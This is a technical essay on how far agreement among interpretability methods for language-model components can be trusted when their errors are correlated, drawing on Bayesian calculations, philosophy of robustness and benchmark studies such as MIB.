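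If the methods err independently, their ratios multiply. Three positive results have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the odds to 16 and the probability to 0.94.

Now suppose that half the time the methods share a single outcome, so that all of them are right or all of them are wrong, and that they err independently the rest of the time. The probability of three positive results is then:

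- If the component matters: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.656
- If it doesn't matter: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104

The likelihood ratio is 0.656/0.104, or 6.3, which raises the probability only to 0.61. The ratio is lower than it would be for independent methods, mostly because of false alarms. Three independent methods would all give a false alarm for 1 in 125 of the components that don't matter, but these methods do so for about 1 in 10. Less frequent sharing also lowers the ratio. If the methods share an outcome only 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is about 20 and the probability is 0.83.

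| Methods, all positive | Ratio if independent | Probability | Ratio if outcomes are shared half the time | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 16 | 0.80 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 64 | 0.94 | 6.3 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 256 | 0.98 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 10 | about 1 million | almost 1 | 4.5 | 0.53 |

### Why a fourth positive result can lower confidence

With shared outcomes, the ratio peaks at three methods and then falls towards 4. After three positive results, a fourth method has a 92 per cent chance of also being positive if the component matters and a 97 per cent chance if it doesn't, so a fourth positive result is slight evidence against the claim that the component matters. The chance is higher when the component doesn't matter because three false alarms almost certainly came from a shared outcome, which the fourth method will repeat. If the component does matter, the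 three results could well have been separate successes, in which case the fourth method has a one-in-five chance of missing the effect.

As the number of unanimous methods grows, the researcher becomes nearly certain that they share one outcome, which gives only as much evidence as a single method would.

In this model, three positive results and one negative raise confidence more than four positive results do. The mixed result can occur only when the methods err independently, so its likelihood ratio is 4 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 16. That gives a probability of 0.80, compared with 0.60 for four positive results. The difference depends on the model's assumption that methods share either all their sources of error or none. Real methods can share one assumption and differ on another, so a disagreement doesn't prove that the rest of their errors are independent.

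*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) found a similar pattern in a model of police line-ups. A witness normally picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. In a few line-ups, a fault in the procedure leads each witness to pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If 1 per cent of line-ups have this fault and the probability of guilt starts at 0.5, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise that probability to 0.95. If only 1 in 10,000 has the fault, ten unanimous witnesses are still weaker evidence of guilt than three.

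A faulty line-up gives no evidence about guilt, so with enough unanimous witnesses the probability of guilt returns to its starting value. In the model of shared outcomes, the probability falls less, to 0.50 rather than the starting value of 0.2, because a shared outcome still carries as much information as one method.

### The effective number of methods

For numerical scores, a simple formula gives the smaller number of independent methods that would be as informative as several methods with correlated errors. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) introduced the formula and examines how much a decision-maker gains by consulting experts who tend to make the same mistakes.

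Let each of k methods have errors with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two. The average of their scores has an error variance of σ² × (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent methods has an error variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives:

- Effective number of methods: n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Three methods with r = 0.8 count as 3/2.6, or about 1.15, independent methods. Ten count as 1.22, and adding more can never raise the total above 1/0.8 = 1.25. When the formulas guarantee agreement, r is 1 and any number of methods counts as one.

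The formula is only a rough guide for yes-or-no results. When methods share an outcome half the time, r is 0.5, so the formula gives three methods a value of 1.5. But their likelihood ratio of 6.3 is about 4 to the power of 1.3, so they are worth only 1.3 methods. The formula's value also never falls as k increases, so it can't show that a fourth positive result lowers confidence.

### Errors, not scores

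Here r is the correlation between two methods' errors, which are the gaps between their scores and the right answers. Any study that runs both methods can calculate the correlation between their scores, but it should not be used as r, since scores can also correlate because both methods are accurate.

| | Accurate methods | Inaccurate methods with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true importance across components | 9 | 1 |
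| Variance of each method's errors | 1 | 9 |
| Correlation between errors (r) | 0 | 0.89 |
| Correlation between scores | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Three methods count as | 3 | 1.08 |

The scores correlate equally well in both columns, but three methods provide almost three times as much evidence in the first as in the second. The 0.983 correlation between attribution patching and activation patching in Llama-3.1-70B therefore can't be used as r.

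Measuring how often methods are wrong requires knowing the right answers, which researchers lack for almost every component outside models with known circuits. Even a few dozen right answers would be too few to show whether two methods' errors are independent. If each method is wrong about 20 per cent of the time, then among 50 components both should be wrong about twice if their errors are independent, and about six times if the correlation between their errors is 0.5. A count of four would be consistent with either.

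The difficulty is worse when errors are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

The value of r also depends on the claim. If the claim is that removing a head lowers the logit difference by 2 on certain prompts, ablation with the stated baseline measures exactly that, so only the other methods can be wrong. But all the methods can wrongly support the claim that a head identifies the indirect object if the head actually favours the first name. A value of r measured for one kind of claim may therefore be far too low for the other.

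### Medical tests and separately written programs

The same problem occurs in medicine. Many tests for infection look for antibodies, which the body takes time to produce, so antibody tests from two manufacturers can both come back negative early in an infection. A third antibody test would add little, but a test for the pathogen's genetic material could detect the infection because it doesn't depend on antibodies.

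Doctors' opinions can overlap in the same way. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts, and explain that experts often have similar training and see the same information. These correlations don't measure how much of the overlap is shared error, because experts who judged every patient correctly would also agree.

Software engineers have tested the assumption of independence in N-version programming, where several teams write a program to the same specification and the system uses the answer most versions give. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, ran 27 independently written versions of one program on a million test cases. The individual programs were very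 reliable, but several failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict.

So having different people write the versions didn't guarantee different errors. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that interest in N-version programming has revived because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. Adding variants of attribution patching to a study also takes little effort, but that doesn't show whether their errors differ from those of the methods already used.

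### Robustness that turned out to be an illusion

Philosophers of science have debated for decades what makes several lines of evidence better than one. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, calls a result robust if it stays the same across independent ways of deriving or measuring it. In his robustness analysis, researchers compare these methods, identify what stays the same, find what conditions this depends on, and explain any exceptions.

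His basic argument is that independent methods rarely all fail. If three independent methods each fail 20 per cent of the time, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.008. The chance that a claim is false once all three support it is a different number, because it also depends on how likely the claim was to begin with. In the example where the claim starts with a 0.2 chance of being true, that number is 0.06.

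Wimsatt warns that failures of independence can go unnoticed for years. His main example is group selection, the idea that natural selection acts on groups as well as on individuals. Nearly all the mathematical models of group selection implied that it rarely matters. Michael Wade then ran experiments on flour beetles in which group selection had a strong effect, and he examined twelve of the models to find out why they had not predicted this.

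Wade found five false assumptions that many of the models shared, each of which made group selection look weaker. Every model included at least three of the five, and five models included them all. The models' agreement had looked impressive because most of their simplifying assumptions differed. Biologists who favoured group selection and biologists who doubted it had both made the shared assumptions. Wimsatt thinks they all followed the same habits of simplification, such as treating a group as just a collection of individuals.

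### When varied evidence confirms less

The variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, varied evidence supports a claim more strongly than repeated evidence of one kind. Hartmann and Bovens tested the thesis in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (2001) using Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other. They and later researchers found that the thesis can fail.

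A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose an instrument has a 20 per cent chance of being reliable, in which case it always gives the right answer. If it is unreliable, it gives a positive result 20 per cent of the time, whatever the truth is. The table shows the likelihood ratio for two positive results from two separate instruments, and for two from one instrument used twice.

| What an unreliable instrument does | Two instruments | One instrument used twice |
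|---|---|---|
| Answers at random each time | 5.06 | 7.25 |
| Gives the same answer every time | 5.06 | 2.25 |

If unreliable instruments answer at random, using one instrument twice is better than using two different ones. An unreliable instrument would give two positive results only 4 per cent of the time, so a repeated positive result is a sign that the instrument works.

In *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013), Claveau objects to this picture of unreliability and treats unreliable sources as systematically biased instead. The thesis then holds when he compares full independence with full dependence, but he finds that between these extremes, more independence doesn't always mean stronger support.

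*The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau and Grenier, 2017) goes further and shows that the thesis can fail however likely the sources are to be unreliable. This holds whether variety means that the sources' reliability is independent or that the sources test different consequences of the claim.

Systematic bias is the more realistic assumption for these methods. Zero ablation on the same prompts gives the same score every time, right or wrong, so repeating it gives no evidence about its reliability. The bottom row of the table therefore applies. Two instruments do better than one in that row, but only because their reliabilities are independent in the model. Two methods that use the same misleading prompts are closer to one instrument used twice.

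### Two meanings of independence

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two kinds of independence that researchers often conflate. Methods are ontically independent if they rely on different materials, assumptions or theories. They are conditionally independent if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning one method's result doesn't help us predict the other's. If this holds both when the claim is true and when it is false, we can multiply the methods' likelihood ratios.

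Two methods that share an outcome half the time are not independent. If the component doesn't matter, both give a false alarm 12 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for two independent methods.

Using different materials isn't enough to meet the condition either. In one of Stegenga and Menon's invented examples, a murderer leaves a blond hair and some type A blood, and a detective wonders whether the murderer comes from La Jolla, as half the suspects do. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60 per cent are blond and 60 per cent have type A blood, compared with 40 per cent for each trait among the others. Each clue alone therefore favours La Jolla, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But only 20 per cent of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40 per cent of the others, so the two clues together count against La Jolla, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

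A shared assumption weakens the evidence from agreement only if there is reason to doubt the assumption. Ablation, attribution patching and direct logit attribution all use the model's output weights, but those weights are known exactly, so using them is no reason to discount an agreement. An agreement should be discounted if the methods all rely on an assumption that could well be false, such as that a set of prompts isolates one detail.

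When methods share a weakness, their agreement is weaker evidence for a claim, but the claim may still be true, as two examples from biology show. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw a structure they called the mesosome inside bacteria, using both light and electron microscopes and several ways of preserving the cells. Most scientists now think that a preparation technique common to these observations produced it. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six kinds of analysis to argue that DNA can transfer traits between bacteria. All six used material purified in the same way, and critics replied that it could have contained up to 5 per cent protein without anyone detecting it. Although this criticism was fair, DNA does transfer traits between bacteria.

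Stegenga and Menon admit that researchers can rarely confirm conditional independence in practice. They also think conditional independence guarantees only some extra support for a claim, not the special force scientists often attribute to agreement.

### Letting the methods vote

A different defence of agreement applies to researchers who don't know which of their methods to trust. In the 1890s, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois estimated household incomes in Philadelphia by comparing several methods he considered imperfect, including using families' own reports and judging by the appearance of their homes. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016), in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*, treat this as a vote in which the researcher accepts the answer most methods give and breaks ties at random.

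Voting can help even when most of the methods are useless. Suppose there are four possible answers and three methods, one of which is always right while the other two guess at random. A researcher who picks one method at random gets the right answer 8 times in 16, compared with 9 times in 16 if the methods vote and ties are broken at random.

Voting has only a small advantage over picking a method at random, and it loses that advantage if the two bad methods always make the same guess. They then outvote the good method whenever they are wrong, so voting gives the right answer only 4 times in 16, half as often as picking at random. Heesen and colleagues assume that the methods answer independently, and leave correlated error to later work. They also say that methods which almost always give the same answer should count as one.

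This can happen with importance scores. In the earlier example of a neuron that switches on when a component is removed, attribution patching and direct logit attribution both overstate ablation's result, but a majority vote would favour them over ablation. Trpin's *Against methodological gambling* recommends withholding judgement when methods disagree, which avoids this error but doesn't help when all three methods are wrong together. Researchers are also less uncertain about these methods than Du Bois was about his, because the formulas show which method measures which effect exactly.

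### Ruling out a rival explanation

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new method adds support when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results did not. He considers this, rather than independence, the right thing to look for. Such a method should give the same result again if the claim is true, but not if the rival is true.

His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827, the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains from one plant jiggling in water. The cause could have been something peculiar to that pollen, so Brown tried pollen from other plants, which moved too. The cause could also have been a vital force in living matter, so he tried powdered minerals, and they also moved. Later experiments varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. By the early twentieth century, the remaining explanation was that unseen movements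 within the liquid were pushing the particles.

These experiments were far from independent because they shared most of their equipment and procedure. A fault in one would have been a reason to doubt the others. Each was still valuable because the one thing it changed was something a particular rival explanation depended on.

Schupbach also derives how much a claim gains when a test eliminates a rival that can't be true at the same time. The gain is larger if the rival was plausible to begin with and fitted the earlier results well. The head that favours the first name in a sentence makes a good example. Suppose the starting probabilities are:

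- 0.2 that the head identifies the indirect object
- 0.2 that it favours the first name
- 0.6 for everything else

Three methods then give positive results on sentences that begin "When Mary and John". Both named explanations make these results certain, while the other possibilities would produce them 10 per cent of the time. The probability of the claim becomes 0.2/(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.06), or 0.43.

| Next result, if positive | What it rules out | Probability of the claim |
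|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients along the head's own path, with the same baseline | Nothing | 0.43 |
| Any number of other methods on the same sentences | At most, everything except the two named explanations | At most 0.50 |
| Ablation again, on sentences that begin "When John and Mary" | The first-name explanation | 0.77 |

The last row assumes that the remaining possibilities would also give a positive result on the new sentences, so the whole gain comes from eliminating one rival explanation. If the first-name explanation had started at 0.02 instead of 0.2, with the difference going to everything else, eliminating it would have raised confidence in the claim only from 0.67 to 0.72. The most valuable result in the table comes from a method the researcher had already used, so it would not add to a count of agreeing methods.

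The main objections concern how widely the account applies. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines its limits when the agreement is between theoretical models rather than experiments. Stegenga and Menon reply that conditional independence remains a good account of one kind of varied evidence. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, also about theoretical models, says that agreement can raise confidence a little without independence, but that reaching high confidence requires showing that every false assumption is independent. The model of shared outcomes partly supports this distinction. In that model, a second positive result raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.60 despite the correlated errors, but no number of positive results raises it above 0.61.

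### Using a list of shared assumptions

Schupbach's account fits claims about components best, because researchers can list most of what ablation, attribution patching and direct logit attribution have in common. Each doubtful item on the list suggests a rival explanation for their agreement. If all the scores use a zero baseline, they might agree because the head writes the same vector on every prompt. If they all come from one form of sentence, they might agree because the head follows the order of the names. Researchers can then ask whether a proposed test would come out differently if that rival explanation were true, which is much easier than estimating r.

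The Bayesian calculation is still useful if it assigns probabilities to the named rivals rather than to a general chance that the methods share assumptions. This also makes Stegenga and Menon's condition easier to judge. Results that are correlated when we know only that the claim is false can be nearly independent once we know which rival is true, because much of the correlation comes from not knowing which one it is. The effective number of methods is a reasonable fallback for someone who has only a set of scores and a rough idea of r.

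A list can be incomplete, as it was for the biologists who modelled group selection, so some probability should go to shared failures nobody has thought of. Suppose the claim starts with a probability of 0.2, and an unlisted failure that would make every planned test positive starts with 0.05. Even if the tests eliminate every other possibility, the probability of the claim can't rise above 0.2/0.25, or 0.8.

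## Adding a check whose errors are different

A fourth method adds little evidence if it uses the same prompts, baseline and output measure as the three that already agree. A researcher with time for one more experiment should therefore check which shared assumptions it avoids. The table compares eight checks with the six assumptions that ablation, attribution patching and direct logit attribution may share. The entries for checks that replace activations apply when the researcher runs the model with the replacement instead of estimating its effect from a gradient.

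| Check | Linearity | Baseline | One component at a time | Output measure | Prompts | Choice of unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact activation patching | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Joint removal | Drops | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Partly drops |
| New baseline | Drops | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| New family of prompts | Drops | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Keeps |
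| Analysis of the weights | Keeps | Drops | Keeps | Partly drops | Drops | Keeps |
| Transfer of an activation to a new context | Drops | Partly drops | Keeps | Partly drops | Partly drops | Keeps |
| Retraining, then repeating the analysis | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| Prediction of behaviour not yet observed | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops |

Analysis of the weights needs no prompts. To test whether a head copies names, a researcher can multiply the embedding of "Mary" by the weights that the head applies to any token it attends to, then by the model's output weights, and see whether "Mary" gets the highest logit. The researcher can repeat this for every name in the vocabulary. But the calculation leaves out the other layers and doesn't show which tokens the head attends to.

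Retraining the model doesn't remove any of the six shared assumptions, because the researcher has to run the same methods on the new model. It can show that a finding isn't an accident of one training run. If the finding doesn't replicate, the claim about the first model isn't necessarily wrong, as in the study of nested brackets.

Testing a prediction about behaviour avoids all six assumptions because it requires only the model's outputs, with no intervention. If a head raises the logit of whichever name comes first, and nothing else in the model depends on the order, GPT-2 small should favour the correct name less strongly when that name comes second. But other heads could cause the same asymmetry, so a correct prediction is weak evidence about this head unless removing it also shrinks the asymmetry. The number of assumptions a check avoids is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is.

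Some checks vary the prompts but can still miss errors caused by a pattern the prompts share. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reruns a circuit search on random subsets of the prompts and keeps only the components that the search selects consistently. A formula then guarantees, at a chosen confidence level, that a kept component would stay in the circuit after a few edits to the prompt set. For example, if each rerun deletes each prompt with a probability of 0.9 and the search still selects a component more than 95 per cent of the time, that component stays in the circuit after any five additions, deletions or substitutions. On language tasks, the method produced circuits with up to 80 per cent fewer edges that were at least as accurate. But if 1,000 prompts all put the correct name first, five edits barely change that pattern, and a head that follows it would pass.

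### From a claim about a head to an experiment

Suppose ablation and attribution patching both indicate that a head matters when a model answers questions such as "What time is it 3 hours before 7:00?" The researcher believes that the head passes the requested operation, addition or subtraction, to later layers. By Schupbach's criterion, the next experiment should eliminate a plausible rival explanation. The head might instead carry general information about the prompt, such as that it concerns clock times, or it might make certain answers more likely whatever the question.

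The researcher then estimates how likely each check is to give a positive result under each explanation. The illustrative figures below start from probabilities of 0.3 for the claim, 0.4 for general information, 0.2 for favoured answers and 0.1 for anything else.

| Check | Positive if the claim is true | Positive if general information | Positive if favoured answers | Positive if anything else | Claim after a positive result | Claim after a negative result |
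|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation on reworded questions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Ablation on questions with different answers | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Transfer from an addition question to a subtraction question | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.16 |

Rewording the questions is useless because every explanation predicts the same result. Changing the answers could refute the claim, but a positive result would barely support it because it wouldn't rule out the most likely alternative explanation. Transfer is the best choice. If the head carries the operation, moving its activation from "3 hours after" into "3 hours before" should push the model towards adding. Even if the claim is true, the table lists only a 0.6 chance of this working, because other parts of the model still carry the instruction to subtract and may outweigh one head.

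The result is useful only with controls. A same-computation control moves the head's activation between two subtraction questions. If this raises the score of the source question's answer just as much, the head is carrying something other than the operation. A same-answer control tests whether the activation carries the answer itself, using a source question with the same answer but a different operation. The transfer counts as positive only if the model switches to the answer that addition would give, and does so more often than in either control.

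### Necessary, decodable and reversible heads

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, June 2026) reports this kind of experiment on Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The prompts included 25 questions each on arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times. Factual questions served as a further control.

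Each head had to pass three tests before the transfer:

- Necessity: setting the head's output to zero lowers the log-probability of the correct answer more on one family of prompts than on the others.
- Decodability: a simple classifier can read information about the task from the activations.
- Reversal: after the ablation, restoring the head's normal activation at the prompt's tokens repairs the damage.

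Quirke looked for necessary heads in 18 combinations of model and prompt family. In 13 of them, a set of five heads clearly mattered more for that family than for the others. Classifiers identified the family from these sets with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93.

On clock questions in Qwen, removing the five selected heads lowered the correct answer's log-probability by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other families. Restoring the leading head, L0H0, at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 per cent of the damage from its removal. These results were promising, but when Quirke moved L0H0's activation from an addition question into a subtraction question, the log-probability of the source question's answer rose by 1.209, less than the 1.338 rise in a same-computation control. The scores of distractors, including impossible answers, moved with the source answer's, so the head was carrying general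 context from the source prompt rather than an instruction to add.

None of the eight heads or sets of heads that passed the reversal test at the prompt's tokens transferred cleanly:

| Model and task | Heads moved | Share of damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in the source answer's log-probability after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | L0H0 | 0.82 | +1.209, but +1.338 in a control |
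| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | L8H11 | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparison | L6H4 | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | Top five | 0.98 | −0.006 |
| Mistral, comparison | L8H1 | 0.95 | Controls moved comparably |
| Mistral, comparison | Top five | 0.83 | Controls moved comparably |

These eight failures are not all independent. The rows cover five combinations of model and task, and each of Mistral's five-head sets includes the single head listed above it. Quirke ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation, and reported the head results without confidence intervals.

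The decodability test was also easier to pass than its name suggests. In Mistral, a classifier could tell from L25H12 whether a question asked for "before" or "after" with an accuracy of 0.56, against 0.5 for guessing. For L8H1, the accuracy in distinguishing five kinds of comparison was 0.04, against 0.2 for guessing. The high accuracies came from using all five heads together to recognise the family of question. A head that doesn't carry the choice of operation can't transfer it, so these failures to transfer are weak evidence that a clearly readable operation would also fail to transfer.

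Quirke checked whether the method could detect a transfer at all. In Qwen, adding a direction known to represent a comparison task raised success from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unspecified, but had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. In one of three small transformers trained to add and subtract, a similar intervention overrode the requested operation 94 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for a control. The other two had no compact representation of the operation to move. The intervention can therefore work, but no test confirmed that it can override an explicit instruction through an attention head in a real model.

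In a further experiment, Quirke avoided the problem with decodability. The operation inside expressions such as (a + b) × c was strongly readable from Qwen's residual stream. Quirke added the direction that distinguished plus from minus while the model generated its answer, trying to switch the operation each way. The model gave the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts each way, so the upper 95 per cent limit on the success rate is about 11 per cent. But one of the two interventions hardly affected the output, so its result is less informative.

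The study therefore gives good reason not to infer a head's function from its importance, but it doesn't show that these heads have no such function. A head could carry "add" in a form that later layers can use only alongside other signals from the same prompt. A failed transfer is compatible with the claim that a head helps to process clock questions, but the claim that it carries a reusable instruction to add requires a successful transfer.

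### When a finer method finds the wrong route

A head or layer may use only part of its activation for a task, so patching the whole activation can mix several functions together. Subspace activation patching swaps the activation only along chosen directions. Distributed alignment search finds these directions by training them until the swap changes the model's answer as intended. This removes the assumption that the right unit is a whole component, but the training adds a new source of error.

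In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) used a toy network of three units to show how this can happen. For an input x, the units take the values x, 0 and x. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x using only the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

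| What is swapped from input 5 into input 1 | Units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The third unit | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The direction that mixes the first two units equally | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last swap succeeds without touching the unit that the network normally uses. The first unit's value differs between the inputs but normally doesn't affect the output. The swap writes part of that difference into the second unit, which is otherwise always zero. A researcher who looked only at the output would find both swaps equally successful.

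Something similar happened in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. Swapping a trained direction in one MLP layer lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the layer's whole activation raised it by about 8 per cent. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. They also trained one on an MLP layer with random weights, which suggests that the direction reflects the layer's position more than anything the layer learned.

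Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these results are facts about how the network represents information, and that ordinary activations often vary along directions that the next layer ignores. They also object to the test for an illusion, which splits a direction into a part the output weights ignore and a part they read, then swaps activations along the part they read. If the effect shrinks sharply, the original direction counts as illusory.

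In the toy network, this test rejects the correct direction. Swapping along the readable part of the third unit raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect. The wrong direction, which mixes the first two units, keeps two-fifths of its effect. If the readable part is rescaled to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code did, both directions keep their full effect and pass, so the test still can't identify the correct one. This is an improvement for the correct direction, whereas Wu and colleagues argue that rescaling makes matters worse. But the toy network has only one output, so the readable parts of different directions differ only in length. An MLP layer writes hundreds of numbers to the stream, and the test could still be useful there.

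Wu and colleagues also question how much the direction in GPT-2 small achieved. It lowered the logit difference by 46.7 per cent but produced the intended answer on only 4.2 per cent of prompts. They interpret the 4.2 per cent as a failure to find any relevant structure. A large percentage fall in the logit difference can correspond to a tiny change in behaviour. If a model chooses between two names and the probability of the correct one falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same.

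This objection weakens the example as a case of successful control, but not the warning about importance scores. Someone who used the logit difference as the output measure would have given the layer a high score because of a route the model doesn't normally use.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) trace much of the problem to how researchers train the directions. They prove that when an activation is split into perpendicular parts and the response is linear, the effects of swapping each part add up to the effect of swapping the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the other parts push the output the opposite way. Training that keeps rewarding a larger change favors such parts. On the CausalGym benchmark, swapping along the trained directions typically scored two to three times as high as swapping the whole activation. Most of the excess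 disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the directions to match a target effect measured without training.

Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,630 places in six small models where swapping the whole activation had no detectable effect. In 4,300 of them, a trained direction still appeared to have an effect. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole swap beside that of any trained direction, which takes only a few forward passes. This check would catch the MLP direction in GPT-2 small. It would miss the toy example, because the wrong direction there has exactly the same effect as the whole swap. It would also flag a direction in the residual stream that Makelov and colleagues had validated as faithful to the model, because that direction lowered the logit difference by 140.7 per cent, compared with 123.6 per cent for the whole stream.

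### Models with known circuits

Researchers can measure a method's errors when they already know the right answers. Tracr, a compiler released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the role of each component is known from the program. InterpBench, from 2024, is a collection of transformers trained to implement chosen circuits, which makes their weights closer to those of ordinary models than the weights Tracr produces.

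*MIB* includes a model of this second kind, trained on the indirect object task. The model's designers know which edges belong to its circuit, so *MIB* can score a method by its AUROC, the probability that the method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5.

No such answers exist for the benchmark's other four models, which range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. For these, *MIB* uses a method's scores to build circuits of increasing size, and replaces all activations outside each circuit with those from matched prompts. One of its measures, the circuit-model distance, is the average gap between 100 per cent and the share of the logit difference that the circuits recover, so zero is the best score.

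Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, published updated results that include both kinds of model:

| Method | AUROC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance in GPT-2 small, same task (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching, mean baseline | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Attribution patching, optimal baseline | 0.77 | 0.30 |
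| Attribution patching, matched prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

The two measures rank the baselines differently. Attribution patching with a mean baseline does slightly better than the matched-prompt version at finding the known circuit, but far worse in GPT-2 small. Part of the gap is probably because *MIB* fills in the missing components from matched prompts when it evaluates circuits, which favours methods that use the same baseline. A benchmark can therefore share an assumption with some of the methods it ranks. Differences of a few hundredths in AUROC between methods could also be noise, since random scores got 0.44 instead of 0.5.

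One team in the shared task averaged the scores of attribution patching and the two versions of integrated gradients, all with matched prompts. On the benchmark's circuit performance ratio, where higher is better, the average scored 2.11 for GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, while the separate methods scored 1.20, 1.85 and 1.82. These scores can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful components can outperform the full model. On multiple-choice questions in Qwen-2.5, the average scored only 0.79, while the best single method scored 1.16. The methods' errors must differ at least somewhat, because averaging could not have helped on the first task if they were identical. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) has since used the benchmark to test RelP on Llama 3.1.

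### Counting the mistakes that methods share

These results give one score per method, so they don't show whether two methods misjudge the same edges. Two methods that each have an AUROC of 0.78 could share nearly all their mistakes or very few.

Hao (2020) comes closer to answering the question in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*. Hao set the weights of small recurrent networks by hand, then tested five methods that assign credit to input tokens. Two of the networks detect whether a string contains certain pairs of letters in order, such as an "a" followed later by a "b". In the string "acb", both the "a" and the "b" should get credit.

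Two networks give the same answers on every string, but one counts letters and the other steps through a fixed set of states. In the counting network, gradient times input and integrated gradients usually credited the right letters. In the network that uses states, gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation and the plain gradient all credited only the last letter. These three methods agreed exactly but were wrong, and no one could have detected the error from the network's behaviour.

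Hao also removed the highest-scoring letter repeatedly until no listed pair remained. In the network that uses states, all three methods required removing 96.0 per cent of the string on average, about the same as random removal at 96.1 per cent. Occlusion, which deletes one letter at a time and measures the change, required 52.6 per cent, and the best possible result was 42.7 per cent. Occlusion therefore still made substantial errors, but they were different from those of the other three methods.

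Researchers could measure shared errors on components by running every method on many models with known circuits and recording which methods were wrong about each component. They would need separate tallies for components inside and outside the circuit, because two accurate methods will agree in both groups even if their errors are unrelated.

Suppose each of two methods flags 80 per cent of the components in the circuit, and both flag 70 per cent. Outside the circuit, each flags 10 per cent of components by mistake, and both flag 6 per cent. If their errors were independent, both would flag only 1 per cent. One positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.1 = 8. Two positive results have a ratio of 0.70/0.06, or about 12, instead of the 64 that independence would give, so the second method adds some evidence but much less than the first.

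Three details would affect the result:

- The right answer has to match the effect that each method measures, whether direct or total.
- Components in the same model share its quirks, so the margin of error depends more on the number of models than on the number of components.
- The study should vary the prompts and baselines as well as the methods, since shared settings could cause more joint errors than shared formulas.

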